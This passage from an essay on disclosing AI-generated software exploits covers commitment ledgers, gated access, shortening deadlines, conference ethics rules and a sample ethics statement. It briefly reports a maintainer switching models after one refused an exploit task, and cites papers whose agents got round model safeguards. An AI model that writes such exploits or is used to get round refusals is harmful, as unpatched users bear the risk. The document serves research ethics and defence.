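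When Anthropic withheld a model, it faced the same problem as an author with unpublished exploits. It wanted to convince people that it had found thousands of serious flaws, but more than 99% of them were not yet fully patched. Professional reviewers checked the most severe findings before Anthropic reported them to maintainers. In public, Anthropic described a few flaws in detail and published cryptographic commitments for others.

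A commitment lets a researcher prove later that a document existed by a certain date, without revealing its contents in the meantime. Suppose the researcher with the electronic lock writes a report on its flaw and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any document into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the report, and changing a single comma would produce a different code. She publishes the code today and the report after the patch. Anyone can then run the report through the same function and check that the codes match. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the document behind each of their commitments no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 7,349 commitments in a public ledger.

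A commitment proves that a text existed when its code was published and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the flaw is real or that the exploit works, and it gives defenders nothing to act on. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the code. Outsiders can confirm only that the text existed by the time the code became public. A dishonest author could commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger and marking them as withdrawn.

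Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims difficult to verify. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Mashable that Anthropic had left out the false-positive rate, a comparison with existing tools, and how much human review was involved. Anthropic later released partial data on false positives. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had engaged the firms itself. It also gave priority to the flaws that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates.

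The promise to reveal details later also proved difficult to keep. Nearly three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit with no details made public. He also found two rules that seemed to conflict. Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but it also generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The policy for 2027 keeps both rules with shorter periods. Authors who adopt a similar policy should give separate dates for announcing a flaw and for publishing its full technical details.

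Other critics were more concerned about who controlled access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) objects to leaving such decisions solely to the internal judgement of a model's creators. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) proposes independent audits, mandatory publication of aggregate results, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, without necessarily making the model widely available.

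Mozilla, Cloudflare and the British government were among those who reviewed Anthropic's model favourably, but Anthropic had given all three access to it, according to Risky Bulletin. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings inside the programme but relaxed the rule in May. Gated access can replace public checking only if the people given access are free to publish what they find, including unfavourable results.

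### Exploits for verified defenders

The company Anyday Security offers gated access to exploits themselves through its service ExploitTotal.ai, which it describes and advertises in *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026). Anyday gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the public advisory and the patch for each of several hundred flaws in browsers and operating systems. It reports that the model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. The company found no public exploit for 80% of the flaws for which the model built a working one.

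Anyone can look up whether AI can exploit a particular flaw, but only verified defenders can download the exploit to test their defences and write detection rules. The announcement doesn't include the criteria for verification or the number of working exploits, and many of the 200 successes may be only crashes.

Anyday Security also claims that attackers already have this capability. If any attacker could rebuild an exploit for about $25, restricting the download would protect few people. The restriction helps to the extent that many attackers can't, perhaps because they lack the software around the model or can't pay for failed attempts. Even then, the public verdicts weaken it, because attackers can spend their money on flaws marked "yes" and skip those marked "not yet".

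Any gatekeeper also has to decide whom to trust. A strict check may exclude a small clinic with no security team or professional references, while a criminal with a registered company might pass. An academic team that offers its code on request has the same problem and fewer staff to handle it. The team should at least write down who qualifies before the first request, keep a record of each copy, and forbid recipients from sharing the code.

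### Publishing everything

An experiment by the security researcher Sean Heelan shows the scientific case for full release most clearly. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he tested two agents on a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He published the experiment code, a detailed write-up and the agents' raw data. The agents had no public exploit to copy, and readers could inspect the records, so he avoided the objection Rohlf raised against Fang and colleagues. But the repository includes some of the exploits, and attackers can read it too.

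Another researcher had different reasons for releasing exploits. On 27 June 2026, the researcher, using the name "bikini", began publishing a collection called Exploitarium, which grew within days to more than 30 exploits for zero-days in open-source projects. The researcher had used OpenAI's models and tools to automate the search for flaws and warned none of the maintainers. In an interview for *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), the researcher argued that working exploits for current software are the best way to teach people and draw them into the field, because reading about an old flaw is less interesting and having to install outdated software puts beginners off.

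Releasing the exploits a few months later would have kept the software's users safer in the meantime, and nobody had asked those users whether they accepted the risk. Beginners may well learn more from a live example, but they could have studied the same exploits after the delay, with the inconvenience of installing an old version.

By 2 July, 13 of the issues had received official identifiers, and maintainers had fixed some of them. The most severe flaw was in libssh2, a component that many programs use for secure connections. Ethan Andrews, an analyst at Federal Signal Corporation, told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The maintainers had written a fix but had not yet formally released it. Andrews also used the collection for defence, writing 44 detection rules and sharing them publicly.

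It is unclear how many of the attacks on libssh2 resulted from Exploitarium. Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same flaw to the company VulnCheck, which disclosed it through formal channels. This duplicate discovery somewhat supports the view that the flaw would not have stayed secret for long. Madani was also already getting the flaw fixed without publishing an exploit.

### How long to wait

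The usual limit in coordinated disclosure has been 90 days. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a new policy in November because language models had made this timetable too slow by making it more likely that several people, including criminals, would find the same flaw.

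As a hypothetical example, if there is a 2% chance each month that somebody else finds a flaw, the chance over three months is about 6%. That monthly rate is close to the upper estimate from 2017. If AI raised it to 20%, the chance over three months would be 49%. With a 90-day deadline, somebody else would then find the flaw almost half the time while users were still exposed.

Project Zero will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI, by contrast, usually publishes only with the explicit consent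 of the vendor or maintainer. This protects maintainers who need more time but lets a reluctant vendor delay publication indefinitely, as some did before full disclosure.

A short deadline can run out before the maintainers have a fix. The security company Wiz reported serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites, on 24 August 2026. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after Wiz reported the flaws. With a strict 30-day deadline, Wiz would have published two days after the acknowledgement and four weeks before the patches. Even with Anthropic's optional 14-day extension, the deadline would have ended two weeks before the patches, although Anthropic can allow more time for unusually complex repairs. If a deadline passes without a fix, researchers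 can publish a warning and any temporary protection they know of while keeping the exploit private.

Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about waiting after the patch. Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich considers the extra 30 days no longer meaningful, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The patch-gap study suggests Silvanovich is probably right about attackers who run capable agents. Other attackers may still need the details or the exploit, and many products take weeks to adopt a fix in a shared component. Authors can reconcile the two positions by urging people to install the patch on the day it appears and releasing any exploit later.

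Conference timetables are much longer than any of these deadlines. For its 2027 security symposium, USENIX asks for final versions of the first group of papers by 14 January, but authors can request an embargo until the event opens on 11 August. That gives a vendor almost seven more months, but the embargo ends on that date whether or not a patch is ready. Neither review nor an embargo is a reason to delay telling a vendor about a flaw. USENIX allows authors to disclose flaws to vendors or the public during review.

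### When a hint is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that secrecy can fail before anyone publishes a patch (summarised in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Open-source maintainers often discuss a fix in public and release it within a week or two. In this case, someone was probing a website for the same kind of flaw about ten minutes after a fix went up for discussion. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories.

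Madhavapeddy then tried it himself. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that his agents could find the exploit before a public patch existed, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". One commercial model refused the task, so he used another.

This is one maintainer's experience, and he knows his software far better than most attackers would. The probes show that somebody was looking for the flaw, not that an attack succeeded. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, described a similar workload. His project received about 20 reports of flaws in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention. His figures show that many people can now find flaws, but not how many of them started from a hint.

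Madhavapeddy considered three ways to respond, and the security newsletter tl;dr sec describes the drawback of each. Maintainers can prepare a fix in a private copy of the project, but they then lose the automated tests that run on the public one. They can ship fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome, but this works much less well for a component inside many other products than for a single program that updates itself. Large cloud companies can block an attack on their own networks, but most open-source projects have no such network.

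A hint used to be a reasonable compromise between secrecy and publication. The researcher with the lock could announce that it had a serious flaw and promise the details in three months. If Madhavapeddy's experience is typical, that announcement would now show attackers where to look before owners had a fix to install. She should therefore say nothing that identifies the product until a fix is ready, including in a talk title or a preprint. She also has less reason to accept a long delay, because every additional person who learns of the flaw may let something slip.

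Attackers' agents weaken partial redaction most. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a lock's software and publishes her paper without the exploit, but names the lock, the part of the software that contains the flaw, and the type of flaw. Leaving out the exploit makes her result harder to check, yet an attacker's agent can use the remaining details to find the flaw. To protect an unpatched flaw, she has to remove everything that identifies it. The Mythos Preview announcement came close to this problem. Carlini and colleagues left one unpatched product unnamed, but they described the kind of program and the kind of error, and only a few programs fit that description. The later ledger is safer because Anthropic does not reveal the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends.

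Redacting the details of an attacking agent still has some value, because a reader who learns that a team has built an effective one still has to design, build and test their own. A hint about a software vulnerability is more useful to an attacker, who can search the existing code for the mistake. Better models will reduce the work of building an agent, so authors should not assume that a redaction made in 2026 will protect anything in 2028.

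### Agents with no single vendor to warn

No single company can fix an attacking agent, so the team that builds one has to decide whom to warn. Fang and colleagues told OpenAI, which was sensible because their agent worked only with GPT-4. If an agent works with several models, the team should also consider warning the makers of the systems it defeats most often, the companies that might detect it, and a coordination centre such as CERT/CC.

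In a related situation, when a finding reflects a pattern that affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information they need before the finding becomes public. A new organisation, Akrites, may make this easier for open-source software. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched it in June to give critical projects a shared response team and one standard channel for disclosure. However, Akrites cannot help with a hospital's badly configured network. Telling a hundred organisations about an agent also makes it more likely that a hint will leak, so the team should give each one only what concerns its own products.

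Timing a release is harder when there is no patch to wait for. A team withholding an agent can set a date for reviewing the decision and list in advance what would change it. If it only promises to release the agent "when it is safe", it may never do so, or may do so whenever a competitor publishes first. The case for release would be stronger if two security companies confirmed that they could detect the agent, or if an equally capable one became public. If the agent did much better with the newest models, the team should keep withholding it. While it withholds the agent, the team can publish the results and the defences that worked.

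### Open science and the exception for adversarial risk

Scientists have good reasons to distrust results they cannot check, and conferences increasingly insist on sharing. USENIX requires every paper for its 2027 symposium to include an appendix that either describes the artifacts and how to get them or explains why the authors cannot provide them. It accepts a paper only on the condition that the authors make their artifacts public if they can.

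The USENIX call for papers makes an exception for artifacts that authors cannot share publicly because of licensing, harm to the people studied, or "adversarial risk". It doesn't define adversarial risk, but the term plainly covers an exploit that criminals could use. USENIX still asks authors to submit these artifacts for review if at all possible and to state which ones will stay private. Only the assigned committee members may see them, under the same confidentiality as the paper. An explicit statement about availability would already improve on the many papers about attacking agents that don't mention it.

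This arrangement answers much of the scientific objection to withholding, because outside experts can examine the evidence. But it is less secure than ordinary gated access. To keep reviewers anonymous, authors must share artifacts through links that do not track who opens them, and the files must stay available throughout the review, which runs from 28 August to 15 December for the first group of papers. A team with an exploit for an unpatched flaw would have to leave it online for three and a half months without knowing who had downloaded it. Such a team should ask the chairs for another arrangement, or submit the logs and explain why the exploit is missing.

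Reviewers seldom have time to repeat an experiment, so authors can also invite an outside witness. A researcher from another university could choose a few of the flaws at random, watch the agent attack them on the authors' machines, read the complete logs, and publish a short signed statement. The witness would not need a copy of the code. Readers would still have to trust one person's judgement, but that person would have much less to gain from the result than the authors would.

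The hypothetical team could use most of these methods. It could publish its scoring rules, its costs and a list of the web pages the model opened. It could also give the prompts to the provider and let a witness see the four new exploits run. By publishing a commitment to those exploits, it could later prove that it had not changed them. In the paper, it should name all thirty programs and urge owners to install every patch, without marking which four flaws have a new exploit. Marking them would show attackers where to start, and owners should already be installing every patch.

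## Writing and reviewing the ethics statement

The hypothetical team has decided what to publish and what to withhold. It explains its reasons to reviewers in an ethics statement, the part of a paper that covers who the work could harm or help, what the authors did about it, and why they went ahead. The leading security conferences differ on whether they require one in every paper, but all of them may reject a paper over its ethics.

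### What USENIX asked for in 2026

For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. Authors had to write a stakeholder analysis, which starts from the people and organisations the work could affect, unless they justified another approach.

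The analysis has to cover the research team, companies and society at large, and it has to separate the effects of the experiment from those of publication. For the researcher who wrote an exploit for an electronic lock, it might begin like this:

| Affected party | Effect of the experiment | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the lock | None, if she tests only her own lock | A reason to install the update, but possibly more burglaries |
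| Tenants whose landlord manages the lock | None | The same danger, with no way to install the update themselves |
| The manufacturer | Staff time spent on her report | Repair costs and lost sales, but a safer product |
| The model's provider | Use of its service to write an exploit | Bad publicity, but knowledge of what to monitor |
| Burglars | None | Possibly a new method |
| The student who ran the tests | Possible loss of an account, or a legal threat | A publication, and perhaps blame if someone misuses it |

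Authors easily forget people like the tenants, who bear the risk but can't do anything about it. Burglars belong in the table because how they use the paper determines how much harm everyone else suffers.

USENIX counts violations of rights as harms even when nobody loses anything tangible. If the researcher had tried her exploit on a neighbour's door without asking, she would have wronged him even if she hadn't damaged the lock or gone in.

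Authors then describe what they did to reduce each harm and which harms they left unmitigated. They must explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it, because a team can run an exploit safely on isolated machines and still have no good reason to release it. If different ethical principles lead to different decisions, authors should explain their choice and justify any assumptions about how likely each outcome is.

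Like Kohno and colleagues, USENIX warns authors against deciding first and then finding an argument for the decision, and accepts that sometimes they should not do the research or publish it. It suggests asking how somebody outside the project would judge the work. Authors also can't rely on an earlier paper's procedure, because the balance of harm and benefit may have changed. If researchers today repeated the first study that showed a language model could write exploits, defenders would learn little, but the code might be far more capable than the original.

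Ethics board approval is not enough to show that a study is ethical, because USENIX does not expect such boards to know security research well. A team's agreement is also not enough if its junior members had no real choice, which matters when the model provider might close an account in a student's name.

If a team discovers harm only after the study is over, USENIX wants the team to admit the harm and describe any attempt to repair it. But USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write a paragraph advising others how to avoid it.

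### How other conferences differ

For 2026, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required a separate ethics section in every paper but let authors with nothing to report write "None" (*IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*). For 2027, authors give the information on a form when they register a paper, then add the section to the paper after acceptance. They may still write "None", but the organisers now encourage them to explain how they reached that conclusion.

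In its 2026 *Call for Papers*, ACM CCS requires an ethics section only from papers that raise potential ethical concerns, and tells authors who are unsure to include one. The NDSS Symposium makes the section optional for 2027, but authors must still anticipate harm from both conducting and publishing their research. The symposium may reject a paper on these grounds whatever its scientific merit.

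| Conference | Ethics section | Rule that matters most for offensive code |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required in every paper | Authors list the harms they have not mitigated |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Recommended | Reviewers judge the implications of the work as well as its conduct |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 | Form at registration, section after acceptance | Authors of new attacks discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm |
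| CCS 2026 | Required where concerns may arise | Authors follow the USENIX 2026 guidelines |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Authors address the consequences of publication |

At the IEEE symposium and NDSS, a committee examines papers that reviewers flag. The IEEE symposium also publishes a short review with each accepted paper. The review lists any concerns the reviewers still have, and the authors may reply. Readers can then see whether reviewers doubted a claim about attackers in a paper they accepted.

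The US Department of Homeland Security has archived *The Menlo Report* without replacing it, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues note, so the conferences now have to keep its principles up to date themselves.

### Required or recommended

USENIX stopped requiring the ethics appendix for its 2027 symposium but strongly encourages one. Reviewers still judge ethics and may ask authors for more information or recommend rejection. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and it wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks.

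Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, provide the best evidence on the choice between the two rules. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 10 senior and 10 junior researchers, finishing the interviews in January 2026. A group this small can show which arguments people make but not how common each view is.

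The main argument for a compulsory ethics section is that the papers with the worst ethical problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. A voluntary rule relies on those authors to recognise the problem. More than half of the interviewees said writing the section had helped them reflect. The section takes little effort when a paper raises no concerns, because a sentence or two is enough. Published sections also give newer researchers examples to learn from.

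The compulsory rule also caused problems. USENIX introduced it for 2025 and rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they had no ethics section. Many of those papers may have been harmless. Two junior interviewees described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared this to strict password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords. Others pointed out that few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

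Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the ethics section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors could use the 2026 questions about affected parties, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed as a checklist, and certify that their paper needs no further discussion. This seems better than either USENIX rule for a conference that receives both mathematical proofs and agents that carry out attacks. The checklist would take a few minutes for a proof, and no one could honestly claim the exception for an attacking agent.

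USENIX's 2027 rule should make little difference to careful researchers who generate offensive code, since their work poses the kind of substantial risk on which USENIX wants to focus its effort. But less careful researchers may describe an attacking agent as an "established" approach because dozens of papers have already presented one, and reviewers who concentrate on the technical results may not question that description.

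### What authors of attacking agents report

The audit of 54 papers by Happe and Cito shows how researchers who built attacking agents handled these questions, mostly before the 2026 rules took effect. Happe and Cito started with 215 results from Scopus, a database of academic literature, and kept 35. To find preprints that Scopus had missed, they screened 186 works that cited either of two early, widely cited papers, and added 19. Every paper had to report results from running its agent.

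The researchers scored each paper on eleven dimensions, based on *The Menlo Report* and the conferences' 2026 rules. They added one dimension that the conferences did not ask about, the effect of future models.

| Dimension | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% had a dedicated section and another 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| Affected parties and their benefits | All named at least one party that would benefit, and 56% named two or more |
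| Harms and benefits | 44% mentioned both, but only 7% explicitly weighed them and gave a decision |
| Dual use | 57% recognised it, including 35% that gave a concrete example or impact |
| Future models | 17% discussed them, but only 4% said they could make misuse worse |
| Protection of the experiment | 91% described at least one measure and 33% described two independent ones |
| Ethics board | Nine papers might have needed a review but reported none, and one reported a screening |
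| New vulnerabilities | The only paper that found any reported them to the vendors |
| Reports to model providers | None of the nine papers that got round a model's safeguards mentioned telling its provider |
| Release | 39% published their code, and 7% withheld or restricted it for stated security reasons |
| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to language-model agents and 24% gave general advice |

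Happe and Cito's main finding is that 57% of the papers recognised the dual-use risk, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation. Most authors had protected their own laboratories, for example with isolated machines or human approval of commands, but those precautions do not protect people whom somebody else attacks with a downloaded copy of the agent.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a mitigation. Happe and Cito counted disclosure to the people responsible for a fix, a stated decision to withhold or restrict the code for security reasons, and defensive advice specific to language-model agents. If general advice such as hardening a system also counts, the share that mitigated the risk rises from 15% to 33%. Their very generous estimate treats every unexplained absence of code as a precaution and every protected laboratory as a sign that the authors had recognised dual use.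 Even then, 96% recognised the risk but only 70% mitigated it.

Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, only seven reported a concrete mitigation. Nine others offered only general advice, and 15 reported neither. Papers that published code or offensive prompts mentioned dual use more often than the others (70% compared with 44%), perhaps because their authors expected objections to the release and wanted to address them.

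The stated benefits were also mostly general. In 72% of the papers, the authors said their agent would make up for a shortage of security testers or give more people access to testing, and in 15% they mentioned helping defenders prepare. The more common claim depends most on releasing a working tool.

Peer review had no obvious effect on these habits. The preprints discussed ethics, harms and dual use about one and a half times as often as the published papers, but the samples were too small for any difference to be statistically significant.

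The audit measures only what authors wrote, so it would miss a team that warned a dozen companies without mentioning it. The results also depend heavily on one person's judgement. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded them again, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement. Both researchers have built attacking agents themselves, and they did not exclude papers because of who had written them. The audit leaves out exploit generators and benchmarks, so it would also have excluded the hypothetical team's study.

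Happe and Cito turned the conference rules into a checklist for offensive research. It covers the points USENIX raised in 2026 and adds several that apply to language models. Authors should explain how better models could change their analysis, tell the provider if its safeguards failed, and advise defenders how to protect themselves against the tool. They should also consult an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, even if the target's owner has agreed, because an accident could affect somebody else. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest this precaution is sensible.

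They doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a harm without preventing it. The USENIX change may make this testable. Somebody could apply the same eleven dimensions to papers from the 2026 and 2027 symposiums and compare how many from each year reported a concrete mitigation.

### Why ethics boards miss the risk

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve government-funded research on human subjects, and universities generally require its approval for other such research too. Elsewhere, similar boards may be optional or may not exist. These boards exist to protect the people researchers study, so a board may correctly decide that it has nothing to review when the people at risk are an attacker's future victims.

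A board can overlook people even when they take part in the experiment. In a study that became known as "hypocrite commits", researchers sent deliberately flawed changes to Linux maintainers, without asking for their consent, to see whether somebody could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software. During peer review, the researchers were advised to consult their board, which decided the study had no human subjects. The IEEE symposium accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after a public controversy. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a board's decision may not be enough, and add that boards often lack the expertise to judge how researchers disclose vulnerabilities.

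Conference committees know more about security, but they see a study only after the researchers have finished it, so rejecting the paper can't stop an exploit from being written. Hantke and colleagues found that authors can sometimes take a rejected paper elsewhere. One interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

Reviewers with a dual-use remit would ask what somebody could do with the results, even if the study had no human participants. They could examine the plan before the first run, while the team could still choose a less dangerous target or stop at a crash. Before publication, they could review the planned release and how far the tool might spread, as Happe and colleagues proposed for the most dangerous capabilities. They could also attach conditions, such as a date for checking whether enough people had installed a patch.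 Hantke and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal for federated review boards, which would provide ethical review at the planning stage.

Such a review would need security specialists with time to spare, and each one who learned about an unpatched flaw could accidentally reveal it. A slow board might also delay useful work. It would therefore make sense to limit compulsory review to studies likely to produce something unusually dangerous, such as an agent that works against many targets or an exploit for equipment that owners can't easily patch.

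A purely voluntary advice service would probably miss the teams that most need it. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had answered authors' ethical questions before submission. It closed partly because few people used it, and the teams with difficult papers might not have realised that they had a question to ask.

### A weak statement and a better one

Suppose the hypothetical team had planned to release everything and had written its ethics statement the night before the deadline. The statement, like the details in the revised version below it, is invented:

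> Our work raises no ethical concerns. We ran every experiment in an isolated environment, and our ethics board confirmed that the study did not need its approval. All thirty flaws are public and have patches. Attackers can already use language models to write exploits, so our work gives them no new capability. Following earlier papers, we release our prompts and all twenty exploits so that others can reproduce our results and defenders can prepare.

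Most of the facts in this statement may be true, but they don't support its conclusion. The isolated environment protected the university's network, and the board decided only that the study had no human subjects. Patches protect only the machines they are installed on. The sentence about attackers needs four premises but supports only one, that some adversary has the capability. Earlier papers may have had different risks, and the statement names no defender who wants the exploits.

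To repair the statement, the team has to do more than improve the wording. It needs evidence that it does not yet have, and it may have to change what it releases:

> To measure how often a commercial model can exploit known flaws, we needed working exploits, because many crashes never give an attacker control. We ran the exploits only on isolated machines, with the model provider's approval. The people most at risk from publication rely on machines that still lack the patches. On 2 November, a public index of internet-connected devices listed about 9,000 such machines, but we could not count those on private networks. Google has reported that at least one attacker turns patches into exploits automatically, and we do not know how many others can. Sixteen of our twenty exploits attack flaws for which we found working public exploits. A colleague outside the project spent two days trying to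 rebuild the other four from public descriptions with the same model, and failed. We therefore think that releasing those four would save some attackers real work. We are withholding all twenty, because releasing only sixteen would help readers identify the programs that the other four attack. We are also withholding our prompts, which we sent to the provider on 9 November. It has not told us whether it will act on them. An outside researcher watched the four exploits run and signed a statement, which we include. We are publishing the success rate and the names of all thirty programs so that owners can see why the patches are urgent. A group of eleven hospitals has agreed to check its machines against the list, but we have no evidence that anyone else will act. The success rate may still encourage attackers, and they can narrow down our list by checking which programs lack a public exploit.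 Last year's model exploited seven of the thirty programs and the current one exploited twenty, so our precautions may not work for long. We will repeat our colleague's test before publication. Two of us need this paper to complete our doctorates.

The revised statement sounds less confident, but a reviewer can check most of it. It gives separate reasons for doing the study and for publishing it. The sentence about Google now supports a narrow claim, and the colleague's failure counts against releasing the four exploits. The team admits it does not know how the provider will respond or how many owners will install the patches.

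A reviewer could still object. One colleague is a small sample, and the 9,000 machines each run at least one of the thirty programs, so far fewer could be exposed to the four new exploits. The hospitals have promised only to check their machines, not to patch them. A reviewer might also think naming the programs gives attackers too much help. Unlike the first version, the statement contains enough detail for the authors and the reviewer to argue about these points.

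### Questions for reviewers

Reviewers can test a statement without repeating the experiment or demanding the exploit. Some answers should lead them to ask for more information:

| Question | A useful answer | An answer to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the study need working code? | A particular claim that a crash or simulation could not support | "To demonstrate real-world impact" |
| Who outside the laboratory could be hurt? | Specific groups, including people who can't install a fix | A list of people who benefit |
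| Which attackers already have this capability, and what would the paper save them? | A dated incident and a timed attempt to reproduce the result | A general report that attackers use AI |
| Who will act on the findings? | Someone the authors have asked | "The security community" |
| Which precautions still work after publication? | Code that stays private, or a defence the authors have tested | An isolated laboratory |
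| What harm remains, and why is it acceptable? | A specific risk and a reason for taking it | None |
| What if the next model is much better? | Results from at least two models and a date for another check | The current model is too unreliable to misuse |

When authors come up with a justification after making their decision, it often conflicts with the rest of the paper. They may claim in the introduction to be the first to show that an attack is possible, then say in the ethics statement that attackers can already carry it out. Both claims can be true if the measurement is what's new, but the authors should explain that. Similarly, they should not describe an agent as highly effective in the abstract and as too weak to be dangerous in the ethics statement.

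Another warning sign is a statement that would fit any paper on the subject. Reviewers should also be suspicious if every ethical consideration favours the release that would most help the paper's chances of acceptance, or if the authors collected all their evidence about risk after finishing the experiments. The most revealing question may be what the authors did differently because of their ethical analysis. If they changed no target, test or release, their original plan may have happened to be sound, or they may have done the analysis too late to affect it.

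A team can reason carefully before a study and still summarize that reasoning poorly, so these signs don't prove bad faith. Authors can make their case easier to believe by writing a dated page of notes before the first run that records the harms they expect, the alternatives they considered, and what would make them stop. They can remove their names and any technical details that would help an attacker, then give the notes to reviewers.

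Reviewers should also judge papers by their risks, regardless of how much the authors disclose. If they reject a paper because its authors admit a small remaining risk, and accept a similar paper whose authors leave it out, the next team will leave it out too. When the remaining risk is too high, reviewers can ask for a narrower release before they consider rejection. That works only if the authors have not already posted the code with a preprint, so reviewers should first check what is online.
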